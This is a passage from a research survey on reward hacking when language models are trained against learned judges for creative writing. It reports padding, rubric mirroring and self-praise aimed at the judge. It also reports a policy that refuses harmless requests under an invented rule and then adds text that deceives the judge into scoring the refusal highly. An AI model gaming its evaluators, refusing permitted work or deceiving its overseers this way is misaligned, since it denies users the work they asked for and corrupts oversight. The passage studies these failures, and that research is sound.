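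Finally, a judge may pick up preferences from text that other models wrote. Jia and colleagues, for example, used Claude's critiques to train their generative judge. Fein and colleagues provide a partial test. The less accurate of their two generative judges was trained to reason before answering by imitating GPT-4.1's explanations. But the imitation and the reasoning were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show which preferences changed. Model-written stories are unlikely to explain the preferences of their reward model, because its training stories all date from before 2023, most of them from 2014 to 2022. However, the underlying Llama model had already been trained on much other text and may have brought preferences of its own.

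## Length, ornate vocabulary and repeated themes

Length is the easiest exploit to measure, because a program can count it. Jia and colleagues compared three models on an internal set of creative writing tasks. They trained two policies from the same base model, one against a reward model and one against a generative judge. The third was a supervised model trained on example texts.

| Model | Mean length of response | Explanation appended to it | Remaining text |
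|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained against a reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 1,455 |
| Policy trained against a generative judge | 1,292 | 58 | 1,234 |
| Supervised model | 1,251 | 125 | 1,126 |

The paper does not give the unit for its length figures. Most of the data are in Chinese, so the figures probably count characters or tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes), not words. Whatever the unit, the policy trained against the reward model wrote 45% more than the one trained against the generative judge. Most of the extra length, 359 of 580 units, consists of explanations in which the policy justifies its own work. If the response length includes these explanations, as it appears to, the writing itself was 18% longer.

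Even the 18% is hard to interpret. This policy ended up producing largely unreadable text, so some of the extra length may be gibberish. The two runs also differed in training data and algorithm as well as the kind of judge.

Sample responses printed by Jia's team suggest that a policy can also add length by offering several versions of an answer. The samples came from two policies that started from the same supervised model. Asked for text for a farewell card to a cat of 15 years, the policy trained against the reward model offered four versions in different styles, while the one trained against the generative judge wrote a single poem. For a photograph on Rome's Spanish Steps, the reward-model policy supplied five captions, each with its own analysis, and the other policy gave one caption and an alternative. Several versions may score well because each gives the judge something more to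 reward, but the user then has to choose among them. In the third example, however, a message to a heartbroken friend, the policy trained against the generative judge wrote the longer response.

### Padding past the ending

An obvious source of the preference for length is the Reddit votes that Fein and colleagues collected, where the longer story won in about two-thirds of pairs before they balanced the data. But when Baldo and colleagues trained their policy against the reward model built on the balanced pairs, it still padded its stories by continuing past their endings.

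The evidence comes from a second run, Dynalize, in which another language model acted as a monitor. Every five steps, it read 32 stories and looked for flaws in the high-scoring ones. Training then penalized those flaws. At step 25, the monitor flagged stories of well over 2,000 words, more than three times the average in LitBench's test set, with extra scenes and epilogues. Five steps later, it described stories that introduced one villain or confrontation after another, each repeating the same display of power.

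By step 45, the original length penalty had lapsed because the sampled stories no longer triggered it, and the monitor restored it with a new description. The stories now ran past a natural ending with repeated epilogues and jumps forward in time. At step 50, the monitor added a penalty for sentimental closing paragraphs that restate the theme and end on a poetic one-liner.

Padding took other forms later in the run. At step 100, the monitor found stories that abandoned their premise to follow the protagonist's charity or movement as it grew into a global institution. At step 180, it found stories in which each revelation led to a question and then another revelation, long after the reader had understood the idea.

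A judge trained on length-balanced pairs might reward padding because the added text contains other features that helped stories win votes on the forum. An epilogue has room for the protagonist's inner thoughts and a family reunion, and an extra confrontation has room for witty dialogue. The judge's score may also be unreliable for a story of 2,500 words, which is far longer than a typical story on the forum. Researchers could test the first explanation by replacing an epilogue with neutral filler of the same length and comparing the scores.

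The monitor's list should be read with some caution. The monitor's instructions named length inflation as a typical pattern, which made it more likely to report padding. It could list a pattern based on evidence from only two of the 16 prompts in a sample, so the listed patterns weren't necessarily common. It also looked for flaws that high-scoring stories shared, but those flaws didn't necessarily cause the high scores.

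### Stock openings, repetition and impressive words

Policies exploit judges through wording as well as plot. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reported three such habits in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to write texts thousands of words long. The training combined a reward model trained on human writing preferences, a reward for suitable length, and a format reward that also penalized repetition.

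The length reward encourages padding. It equals 1 when the response falls within a target range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A shorter response receives its length divided by the lower limit, so a 1,350-word draft receives 0.5. The policy can double this reward by restating what it has already written until the draft reaches 2,700 words.

The team calculated a separate advantage for each reward and averaged the three:

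A = (A_length + A_writing + A_format) / 3

Suppose a padded draft has an advantage of 1 for length, −0.5 for writing and 0 for format. Its overall advantage is about 0.17, so training makes it more likely even though the reward model for writing scored it below the group's average.

The repetition penalty should keep such padding from raising the reward, but the policy sometimes avoided the penalty by changing the wording slightly. One check looked for repeated n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. "The rain fell softly on the empty street" and "Rain was falling gently over the deserted road" mean nearly the same thing but share no run of even two words. A second check, for overlapping sentences, also missed some of the altered passages.

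Formulaic openings such as "Early morning..." were another habit, because they reliably earned good scores from the writing reward model. Wu and colleagues think these openings make a text seem more coherent without adding substance to the story. An opening should also be easy for a policy to learn, because every response has one, it takes only a few words, and it can stay the same whatever follows.

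The third habit was inserting sophisticated-sounding words where they added nothing. The reward model had a mild bias towards certain terms, and the policy used them, which made its text look more expert. Even a mild bias may be enough to produce this habit, because words are easy to add. The policy that Wang, Hao and colleagues trained also started using favoured words much sooner than self-praise.

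Wu's team describes these habits as occasional and gives no counts. It added stricter checks, which it says substantially reduced the most common habits. The finished model still wrote well by several measures, and human annotators preferred it to two much larger models. It scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, but the team warns that the small model that grades this benchmark may also be vulnerable to tricks with words and sentences. The inserted keywords could therefore have raised the benchmark score as well as the reward.

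This kind of ornament appears in a ghost story that the team published as a sample of the model's work. The model's task was to write a very frightening story with clear logic. Within three paragraphs, a door creaks like a dying man's gasp, the house feels like a lung holding its breath, a fridge hums like a giant insect, and silence falls "like a guillotine". The narrator also remembers being rocked to sleep by their mother, but a paragraph later the story reveals that she died giving birth to the narrator. A judge that rewards similes could score the passage highly and miss the contradiction. One sample can't establish that training caused the problem, since the model may have written this way beforehand.

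### Imitations of depth

The first penalty in the Dynalize run, at step 10, was for circular pseudo-profound dialogue, the monitor's term for exchanges in which characters trade lines that sound dramatic but contradict or merely repeat one another. In the monitor's example, one character wishes to die, the other replies that he is already dead, and the exchange continues in the same solemn tone without making sense.

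Because this pattern appeared so early, the policy probably learned it in earlier training, and the judge then reinforced it. The pattern resembles the nonsense that GPT models rated highly in Heilig's experiment, but the judges are different, and Baldo's team did not test whether removing the dialogue would lower a story's score.

Other penalties concerned dialogue and plots that are coherent but make an easy show of importance:

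| Step | Pattern | What happens in the story |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Cosmic stakes | A sheep turns out to be preventing the destruction of a continent |
| 55 | Dialogue as lecture | A god explains the nature of destruction at length |
| 85 | World as metaphor | A whole society, built around something like toothpaste, stands for one emotional lesson |
| 90 | Prompt as refrain | A phrase from the prompt recurs word for word in place of development |
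| 95 | Instant conversion | A villain or sceptic hears a short speech and adopts the hero's view |
| 135 | Vindicating twist | A late arrival reveals that the hero's harmful act secretly saved many lives |

Some of these patterns fit what is known about the judge's training data. Fein and colleagues noticed that popular stories on the forum often had an unexpected twist, so a judge trained on the forum's votes could reward twists in general. A twist needs preparation to work, but a policy can add one to any story in a paragraph, and the judge may not notice that the preparation is missing.

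The monitor also found plain errors in high-scoring stories. At step 15 it flagged broken phrases and stray non-English characters in the middle of sentences, and at step 110 it flagged story characters whose names changed partway through. The judge evidently penalized these errors too little to keep the stories out of the high-scoring group, though it probably doesn't reward them.

The judge's scores give a rough estimate of how much the patterns raised the reward in total. Over steps 150 to 200, the policy trained without penalties averaged 12.19 from the reward model, and the policy trained with them averaged 10.93. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores predict that readers would prefer the unpenalized policy's story about 78% of the time. The two policies may differ in other ways too, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the listed patterns.

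### One theme for every prompt

Repetition was most extreme in the run without penalties, where Baldo and colleagues trained against the reward model alone. They tested saved versions of this policy on 971 story prompts not used in training. After 200 training steps, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The team describes the policy as having collapsed to a single theme, although one word is a crude measure of a story's theme.

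They don't explain why the judge favoured the space setting. Stories set in space may have done well in the Reddit votes. The setting may also have appeared alongside something else the judge rewarded, such as enormous stakes, which would fit the penalty for cosmic stakes in the Dynalize run. Rewriting the same stories so they are set on Earth and scoring both versions would help separate these possibilities.

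A theme can take over even if the judge prefers it only slightly. Suppose 2% of a policy's stories share a theme, and each training step raises the odds of the theme by 5%. After 100 steps, 73% of the stories have it, and after 200 steps, 99.7% do. Real training is less regular, but a small preference can compound in the same way if it applies to most prompts. Once every story for a prompt has the theme, nothing pushes the policy back towards variety.

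The same run changed the policy's reasoning, which it writes before the story and which the reward model does not score. The share of these reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% at the start of training to 59% at the end.

The habit of naming the forum in the reasoning could have spread without helping the policy. Each update strengthens the reasoning along with the story, so a phrase can become common merely by accompanying good scores. But the name could also be useful, since the judge was trained on that forum's votes and naming the forum may lead the policy to write what its voters like. To find out, researchers could remove the name from the reasoning, have the policy write the story again, and compare the scores. Baldo's team is concerned about the repetition because developers read reasoning traces to monitor models, and traces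 that have been reduced to stock phrases may be less informative.

Repetition alone does not prove that a judge caused it. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found that 16 models overused a small set of words, opening phrases and rhymes across 1.1 million poems, and *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces a recurring tale about a lighthouse keeper to training texts. In the run by Baldo and colleagues, the evidence that the judge contributed is that repetition increased as the policy trained against that judge.

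### Why a judge misses repetition

Using the word "galactic" doesn't make a story worse, but it is a fault if someone asks for a ghost story, a romance and a fable and all three are set in outer space. Baldo's team gives a similar example from a policy trained to reply as a counselor. The share of its replies that started with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. No single reply is worse for starting that way, but someone who talks to the model every day will soon notice the repetition.

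The problem can also arise when each user sees only one text. Doshi and Hauser (2024), cited in *Narrative Flattening* (2026), found that AI help improved individual stories but made them less varied as a group. Each writer may be happy with the result, while a magazine editor who reads hundreds of submissions sees many similar ones.

A judge that reads one text at a time cannot detect this, because the fault is not in any one text. For a given prompt, training tries to raise the average reward:

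average reward = sum of π(y) × r(y) over all possible texts y

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes text y, and r(y) is the judge's score for it. A text's score does not depend on how many others resemble it. Suppose one story idea scores 7.1 and nine others score 7.0. The policy earns the highest average score by using the 7.1 idea every time. A person reading ten stories would probably give up 0.1 points for some variety, but the formula has no term for variety.

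A penalty for drifting from the starting model provides some protection. With such a penalty, full optimization gives:

odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / k)

The constant k sets the strength of the penalty. If two ideas were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when k is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely when k is 0.01. The penalty therefore has to be strong to preserve variety, but a strong penalty also limits how far the writing can improve. Wu and colleagues trained their model without this penalty.

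*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) also argues that when a policy settles on a narrow range of texts, each text can still score well on every quality that developers measure, so the loss appears only in properties of the whole collection, such as diversity. A model judge can detect some of the loss if developers ask it to assess diversity, but most standard training setups don't include this check. Judging texts in pairs doesn't solve the problem, because both may have the same habit.

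Dynalize had this limit too. Its monitor read 32 stories at once and could detect similarities among them, but the judge that applied the penalties saw one story at a time. The monitor's instructions therefore required a rule that the judge could apply to a single story, which excluded rules like "Too many stories are set in space." None of the 15 penalties from the run penalizes repetition of a theme, though the one against cosmic stakes comes closest. A ban on the word "galactic" would be easy to apply, but it would also penalize a story whose prompt calls for a galactic empire.

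The same kind of repetition has appeared in a commercial product. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's models began adding goblins, gremlins and other creatures to their answers with GPT-5.1, and mentions of "goblin" then rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, during which a reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. This is firmer evidence than Heilig's inference about GPT-5's odd metaphors, because OpenAI could examine its own rewards.

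The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as responses in other modes. The Decoder reports that a feedback loop in training then spread the habit to the other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

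## Self-praise, rubric mirroring and other text written for the judge

A policy can also write text for the judge, such as a closing note on how well the story meets the request. Unlike extra scenes and ornate words, the note isn't part of the story, and most readers have no use for it, but the judge gives the story and the note a single score.

### Self-praise

Jia and colleagues describe policies that append long explanations of how perfectly a response meets the user's requirements, even when it doesn't. These explanations appear to have made up 22% of the average response from the policy trained against a reward model, compared with 10% for the supervised model and 4.5% for the policy trained against a generative judge.

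The supervised model's 10% suggests that the habit can come from example texts, before any judge is involved. A judge that favors explanations can then reinforce it. But the figures don't show how much reinforcement learning changed the habit in either policy, because both started from an untuned base model for which Jia's team gives no explanation length.

The generative judge may have discouraged self-praise because it critiques a text before scoring it, which gives it a chance to compare the note's claims with the story. A training rule may also have helped. Each of a group's 16 rollouts earned +1 or −1 from its comparison with a reference text, and the team discarded any group whose rewards summed to more than about 9 or less than about −9. The rule was meant partly to keep the policy from learning superficial patterns to which the judge was oversensitive.

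Suppose self-praise decided every comparison and the reference text had none. If two of the 16 rollouts praised themselves, the rewards would add up to 2 − 14 = −12, and the rule would drop the group. If eight did, the sum would be zero, and training would reinforce self-praise at full strength. The rule can therefore block a decisive exploit while it is rare, but not once half the rollouts use it. Jia's team changed the judge and the training algorithm together and did not test the rule separately, so the cause of the gap remains unknown.

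A simple experiment would show how much a given judge rewards self-praise. Researchers could score the same stories with and without a closing note, then attach the same note to good and bad stories. If the note raises the score of a story it describes falsely, the judge is rewarding the claim itself. Readers should also see the versions with and without the note, because a short explanation can be useful to someone who asked for a wedding speech and wants to know why the draft leaves out a joke.

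Policies trained on other tasks have learned the same habit. He and colleagues (2025), cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, saw models write long evaluations of their own work that fooled judges that used rubrics, and proposed criteria that penalize such self-evaluations. Developers can also check rollouts for flattery and similar habits and write rules against what they find.

The judge's instructions in *OPD Before RL* (2026) include an unusually careful rule for discounting text aimed at the grader. For each criterion, the judge decides whether an ordinary grader would mark it as met, and whether it is still met once such text is excluded. The instructions exclude text that mentions the rubric, the grader or the score to win credit, and text that announces content that never appears. An example of the second kind in fiction would be an opening that promises an unreliable narrator when everything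 the narrator reports is true.

Under the same instructions, the judge should not treat weak prose or ordinary mistakes as reward hacking, or let a self-certifying sentence cancel merit elsewhere. Fiction needs a further exception, because a story can comment on itself for good reasons. A writer may intend the narrator to apologize for the ending, and Fein and colleagues found that self-referential storytelling helped stories win votes. A rule against all self-reference would penalize such stories along with the self-praise.

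### Rubric mirroring

When the judge uses a rubric, a policy can raise its score more subtly by working the criteria into the story. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this rubric exploitation, where a response scores well on the criteria while violating their spirit. A template for revising rubrics in *AMARIS* (2026) gives an example that applies to fiction, in which a criterion for wit invites sarcasm. This example is an illustration, not a measured result.

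Commercial developers train on qualities like these. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI had its Kimi K2 model write responses to a wide range of prompts, and another instance of the model compared the responses in pairs against three rubrics. The core rubric included clarity and relevance.

The following example is invented. A prompt asks for a scene in which a fisherman comes home after years away, and the rubric has three criteria:

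- The scene uses sensory detail from at least three senses (2 points).
- The main character faces an inner conflict (2 points).
- The ending returns to an image from the opening (1 point).

One rollout mirrors the rubric:

> He saw the grey harbour and heard the gulls. He smelled tar, tasted salt and felt the cold rail under his hands. He was torn between staying and leaving. At last he looked back at the harbour, as grey as when he had arrived.

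Another does not:

> Someone had painted his boat green. He asked the boy on the quay whose it was, and the boy gave his brother's name. He let the ferry whistle twice before he picked up his bag.

The mirrored scene meets every criterion and scores 5/5. The other scene has little sensory detail and no returning image, so it scores 2/5 even with a judge that detects the conflict. Many readers would prefer this second scene because it gives the fisherman a specific reason to hesitate.

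Adding a penalty for naming the senses one after another would put the other scene ahead only if the penalty had a weight of more than 3, which would make it the heaviest item in the rubric. With a weight of 1, the mirrored scene still wins by 5/6 to 3/6. Even with the heavier weight, the policy could avoid the penalty by spreading the five senses over five paragraphs.

A policy can learn to mirror a rubric without ever seeing it. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy saw only the question, and it learned from the rewards which features earned credit. Each question had its own rubric, so the policy could exploit only what the rubrics had in common. Scoring every story against one fixed list makes mirroring easier, because the same sentence, such as one about salt and gulls, can earn credit for almost any prompt.

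### When the judge credits unmet criteria

A high rubric score can mislead for two reasons. The judge may mark criteria as met when they aren't, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud's team separated these failures by having the same responses graded by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training.

The main policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The team trained it separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. On responses from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The stronger judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

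Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria for which the judge had just begun to give credit:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 13 of those points, the rate is 65%. The measure is conservative because credit doesn't count as false if even one panel model accepts it.

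| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel found that about two-thirds of the newly rewarded criteria were not met. This would have been hard to foresee from the judge's error rate before training, when it wrongly credited only 10% of all medical criteria. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because their denominators differ. Training concentrates on the judge's errors because the criteria that the judge credits too easily are often the easiest to earn reward from. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical questions.

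The loss also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a related measure, the share of all criteria that the training judge credits but a stronger judge rejects. This share also includes false credits that the policy received from the start.

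The team then had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 false credits and sorted the explanations into three groups. The examples from fiction below are invented.

| Judge's mistake | Share of false credits | A comparable mistake with a story |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Two sisters must quarrel and make up, but they only quarrel |
| Treats something absent or unstated as present | 34.6% | Guilt must change what the narrator does, but he only feels guilty |
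| Accepts something related but less specific | 29.4% | The setting must drive the plot, but the story only describes it |

These proportions barely changed during training and differed little between subjects or judges. The weak judge made about seven times as many false credits as the stronger one, but the kinds were much the same. A better judge therefore leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit but doesn't eliminate any type of error. The sorting isn't fully independent evidence, because GPT-5.4 was also on the panel that decided which credits were false.

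### A warning sign without a second judge

The panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge at all. They put the rubric into the policy's own instructions and had it write ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the same policy would find those responses if it had not seen the rubric:

gap = average of (ℓ without the rubric − ℓ with the rubric)

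Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of a response. The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as what the policy writes without seeing the rubric becomes more like what it would write if shown the rubric.

Within each run, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. In the runs with the weak judge, the gap was therefore enough to show when the policy had stopped improving, while the judge's own score kept rising until the end or very near it.

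The gap measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric. In the runs with the stronger judge, the gap kept improving to the end, yet when the panel models compared responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy. In fiction, for example, a policy shown a criterion about sensory detail might respond by listing the senses. The gap would then close as the policy learned to write the list without being shown the criterion.

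### When the rubric omits what matters

The clearest evidence about omissions comes from the medical run with the stronger judge. Mahmoud's team had the same panel of three models compare the policy's responses from before and after training, both with and without the rubric. The panel chose the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but chose the untrained policy on 78.4% without it.

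Ratings on a seven-point scale show what training had changed:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including things, and the policy had learned to include more. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether statements are true or penalize unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

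Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric writer can list the facts and disclaimers an answer should contain far more easily than all the ways it could be bloated, misleading or subtly false. Some of these facts and disclaimers are also very easy to add. A policy can satisfy a criterion about medical advice with a stock sentence telling the reader to consult a doctor, even if the rest of the answer is unsafe.

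Overall quality on the science questions fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge, but by only 0.31 with the stronger one. Even with the stronger judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

The evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is correlational. The team didn't test this by rebalancing the rubrics and training again, and it ran each configuration only once. The panel that preferred the untrained policy was also made up of models, although its members agreed with medical and scientific experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another.

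### How far the result carries to fiction

These percentages can't be applied to stories, because the study did not cover creative writing. The cause of the false credits should still apply, and may be stronger. One medical criterion requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A judge can look for that statement, but it can't check in the same way whether two characters have distinct voices, which leaves more room to credit a weak attempt.

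The imbalance between wanted and unwanted features is also likely to arise in fiction. A teacher can write down "vivid setting", "rising tension" and "a change in the main character" within a minute, but the ways a story can be dull are harder to list. The monitor's 15 penalties in the run by Baldo and colleagues are an attempt at such a list, and the monitor wrote each one only after the fault had appeared in high-scoring stories.

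Stricter judging works better in medicine, where a judge that infers an unstated claim is making a mistake, but this lesson may not carry over well to fiction, which often depends on what a story leaves unstated. In the invented harbour scene, the fisherman never says that he is torn, and the reader infers it from the missed whistles. A judge that credits only explicit statements would take away the two points for inner conflict and give the better scene a score of zero. Training with such a judge would teach the policy to have its characters announce their feelings.

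The comparison without a rubric is also less reliable for stories. Medical answers can be right or wrong, so the panel can judge their accuracy even without a rubric. It would have to judge fiction by its own taste, and Heilig's experiments show how odd a model's literary taste can be. A proper test would train a policy on a rubric of literary craft, then ask readers who have not seen the rubric to compare its stories with those the same policy wrote before training.

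### Text that deceives the judge

A policy that praises itself or mirrors a rubric usually still attempts the task. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a policy learned to get high scores without attempting it.

The experiment has the same design as the one by Gao's team, with a strong model in place of human readers. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored responses to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were trained on about 164,000 examples to predict its scores.

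Some of these smaller judges learned to give a score directly. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for accurate predictions:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81

A prediction that was off by three points earned 0.89, and one that was off by nine earned 0. The team used each judge to train three small policies for up to 1,200 steps.

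Judges that scored directly led to ordinary reward hacking. Most policies eventually received the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while the reference judge's scores fell sharply. With larger training judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. As training went on, the policies scored higher with both the training judge and the reference judge. The reference score rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then climbed quickly. Because both scores rose, these runs showed no reward hacking by the usual test.

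Liu's team then read the policies' outputs. The Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused harmless requests, citing an invented rule against them. It then added text that presented the refusal as the correct response and assessed it favorably. It did this consistently in the roughly 100 examples the team inspected. The sudden rise in the reference score probably came when the policy learned this strategy.

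The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's response with one from a fixed baseline model. The benchmark has 250 creative writing prompts and 500 difficult technical ones. The scores below are win rates corrected for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy trained against a judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
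| Llama policy trained against a judge that scores single texts | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

An 8-billion-parameter model thus appeared to write about as well as DeepSeek-R1, and nearly as well as o3, by misleading the judge instead of answering the prompts. The margins of error are around two points, so the exact order near the top means little. The comparison models and GPT-4.1 date from 2025 or earlier, and the experiment doesn't show whether newer judges would also overrate such text.

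The policy trained on pairwise comparisons also invented extra requirements for the task, which its own text met and the competing response did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and mark the competing response down. Without the style correction, this policy won 99.2% of the creative writing comparisons.

Creative writing may be especially exposed to such tricks. A judge of fiction has no correct answer to check against, so its verdict depends heavily on how it interprets the task, which the deceptive text misrepresents. The policy trained with a judge that scores single texts did far better on creative writing than on difficult prompts, which fits this explanation. But the two parts of the benchmark use different baseline models and judge instructions, and the policy trained on pairs did nearly as well on the difficult prompts as on creative writing.

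The evidence for this result is also narrower than the scores suggest. The policies trained from two Qwen models did not reach the same level on the benchmark, which Liu's team attributes to differences in the starting models. The policies also trained on general instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how soon a policy trained only on stories would learn such a strategy.

### Why the reasoning judges passed the deception on

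Liu and colleagues trained another set of reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the reference judge's written reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained this way agreed with the reference judge almost as well as the one that had imitated its reasoning (85.1 compared with 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet policies trained against it hacked it in the ordinary way, scoring high with the training judge and low with the reference judge.

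The team concludes that a reasoning judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to be effective. But a judge that imitates another's reasoning may also inherit its weaknesses, so that text that fools the imitator also fools the original. This could explain why the reference score rose. Shared reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 was also fooled and had no part in training the judges, but GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models and may share weaknesses.

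Longer reasoning had a similarly ambiguous effect. The team compared 8-billion-parameter judges that wrote about 43 tokens, 200 tokens or 982 tokens before scoring. Agreement with the reference judge rose with reasoning length, from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and policies trained against the judges that reasoned longer generally scored better with the reference judge. Those better scores don't show that the responses improved if they came from deception, as they did in the outputs the team inspected.

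Raychev and colleagues found that judges that only gave an answer usually trained better story writers than judges that reasoned first, while Liu's team found the reverse. But the reasoning judges came out ahead in Liu's experiment at least partly because high scores went to text that no reader would accept as an answer. The experiment shows that reasoning judges can push a policy towards exploits that also work on other judges, but not that they train better writers.

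### Defences that failed

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the ordinary hacking with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly, using penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy hacked the judge at every weight. Gao's team had also found that such a penalty did not measurably improve quality.

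They also gave that judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the reference judge. The rubrics raised its agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge's. But the policies trained against it still scored high with it and low with the reference judge. Greater accuracy on a fixed set of responses again did not make the judge safe to train against.

Neither test used a reasoning judge. The tests show that the penalty and the rubrics failed to stop ordinary hacking, but not whether either would have kept a policy from learning the deceptive refusals.

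From the start, the judges had instructions to check for text crafted to win a high score and to treat any such response as very poor. The instructions also marked where the response began and ended. After finding the deceptive refusals, the team rewrote the instructions to target that pattern and added rules to the system prompt, which a model is supposed to prioritize over the text it is judging. The reference judge still failed to detect the strategy after several attempts.

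That result is a reason to be cautious about any defence that consists only of instructions, including the careful instructions in *OPD Before RL*. The rubric revisions in *CARE* (2026) also depend on detection, since a model must detect an exploit before it can write a criterion against it. Liu's team found the deceptive refusals only by reading the outputs.

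## Slop metrics

Slop refers to words, phrases, names and sentence patterns that a model uses far more often than human writers do. Researchers measure it with programs that can count these patterns in every story from a training run, which is more than anyone could read. The counts aren't affected by a flattering note or an invented rule that might sway a judge. If a pattern becomes much more common during training, the judge may be rewarding it.

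### The Antislop fingerprint

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, call the list of a model's most overused expressions its slop fingerprint. To make the list, they ask the model for 2,000 stories of 1,000 words each, based on Reddit writing prompts. A program then counts every word, bigram (two words in a row) and trigram (three in a row). It drops common words such as "a" and "above" before counting bigrams and trigrams, so "voice barely above a whisper" becomes "voice barely whisper".

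The program divides the model's rate for each pattern p by the rate in human text:

ρ(p) = f_model(p) / f_human(p)

If a word occurs 40 times per million words in human fiction and 1,200 times per million in a model's stories, the ratio is 1,200 / 40 = 30. In stories of 1,000 words, a reader would see the word about once per story in the model's writing, compared with once every 25 stories in human fiction.

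A pattern can also have a high ratio because of a single story. If a story has a sailor called Osric, it may use his name 40 times, while hardly any human text contains it. The program therefore keeps only patterns that appear in responses to at least three prompts. The fingerprint consists of the 120 words, 40 bigrams and 40 trigrams from these with the highest ratios.

For Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, some of the ratios are enormous:

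| Pattern | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|
| elara | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |
| felt profound sense | 550 |

Ratios this large depend on very small human rates, and they don't show how often a reader meets the pattern. Suppose one word rises from 0.1 to 30 uses per million words, and another from 400 to 2,000. The first word has a ratio of 300 but appears only about once in 33 stories of 1,000 words. Readers may find the second word more tiresome because it appears twice per story on average, but it ranks far lower in the fingerprint because its ratio is only 5.

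If a pattern never occurs in the human text, its ratio is undefined, so the team's software handles such patterns separately. Its sample settings reserve 480 of the 2,000 places in the pattern list for such words and phrases.

Because fingerprints differ between model families, Paech's team recommends making a new list for each model. They also use the lists to suppress overused phrases, either while a model writes or through further training. They did not use human readers, so the ratios measure what a model overuses but not which habits people notice or mind.

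### EQ-Bench's slop score

EQ-Bench, the benchmark that Baldo's team used for its independent score, also publishes a slop score. *Output-Space Search* (2026), which used it as a measure of stereotyped writing, describes how it works. The program checks a text against a fixed list of overused words and trigrams, looks for contrasts of the form "not X, but Y", and combines the results:

slop score = 0.60 × slop words + 0.25 × "not X, but Y" + 0.15 × slop trigrams

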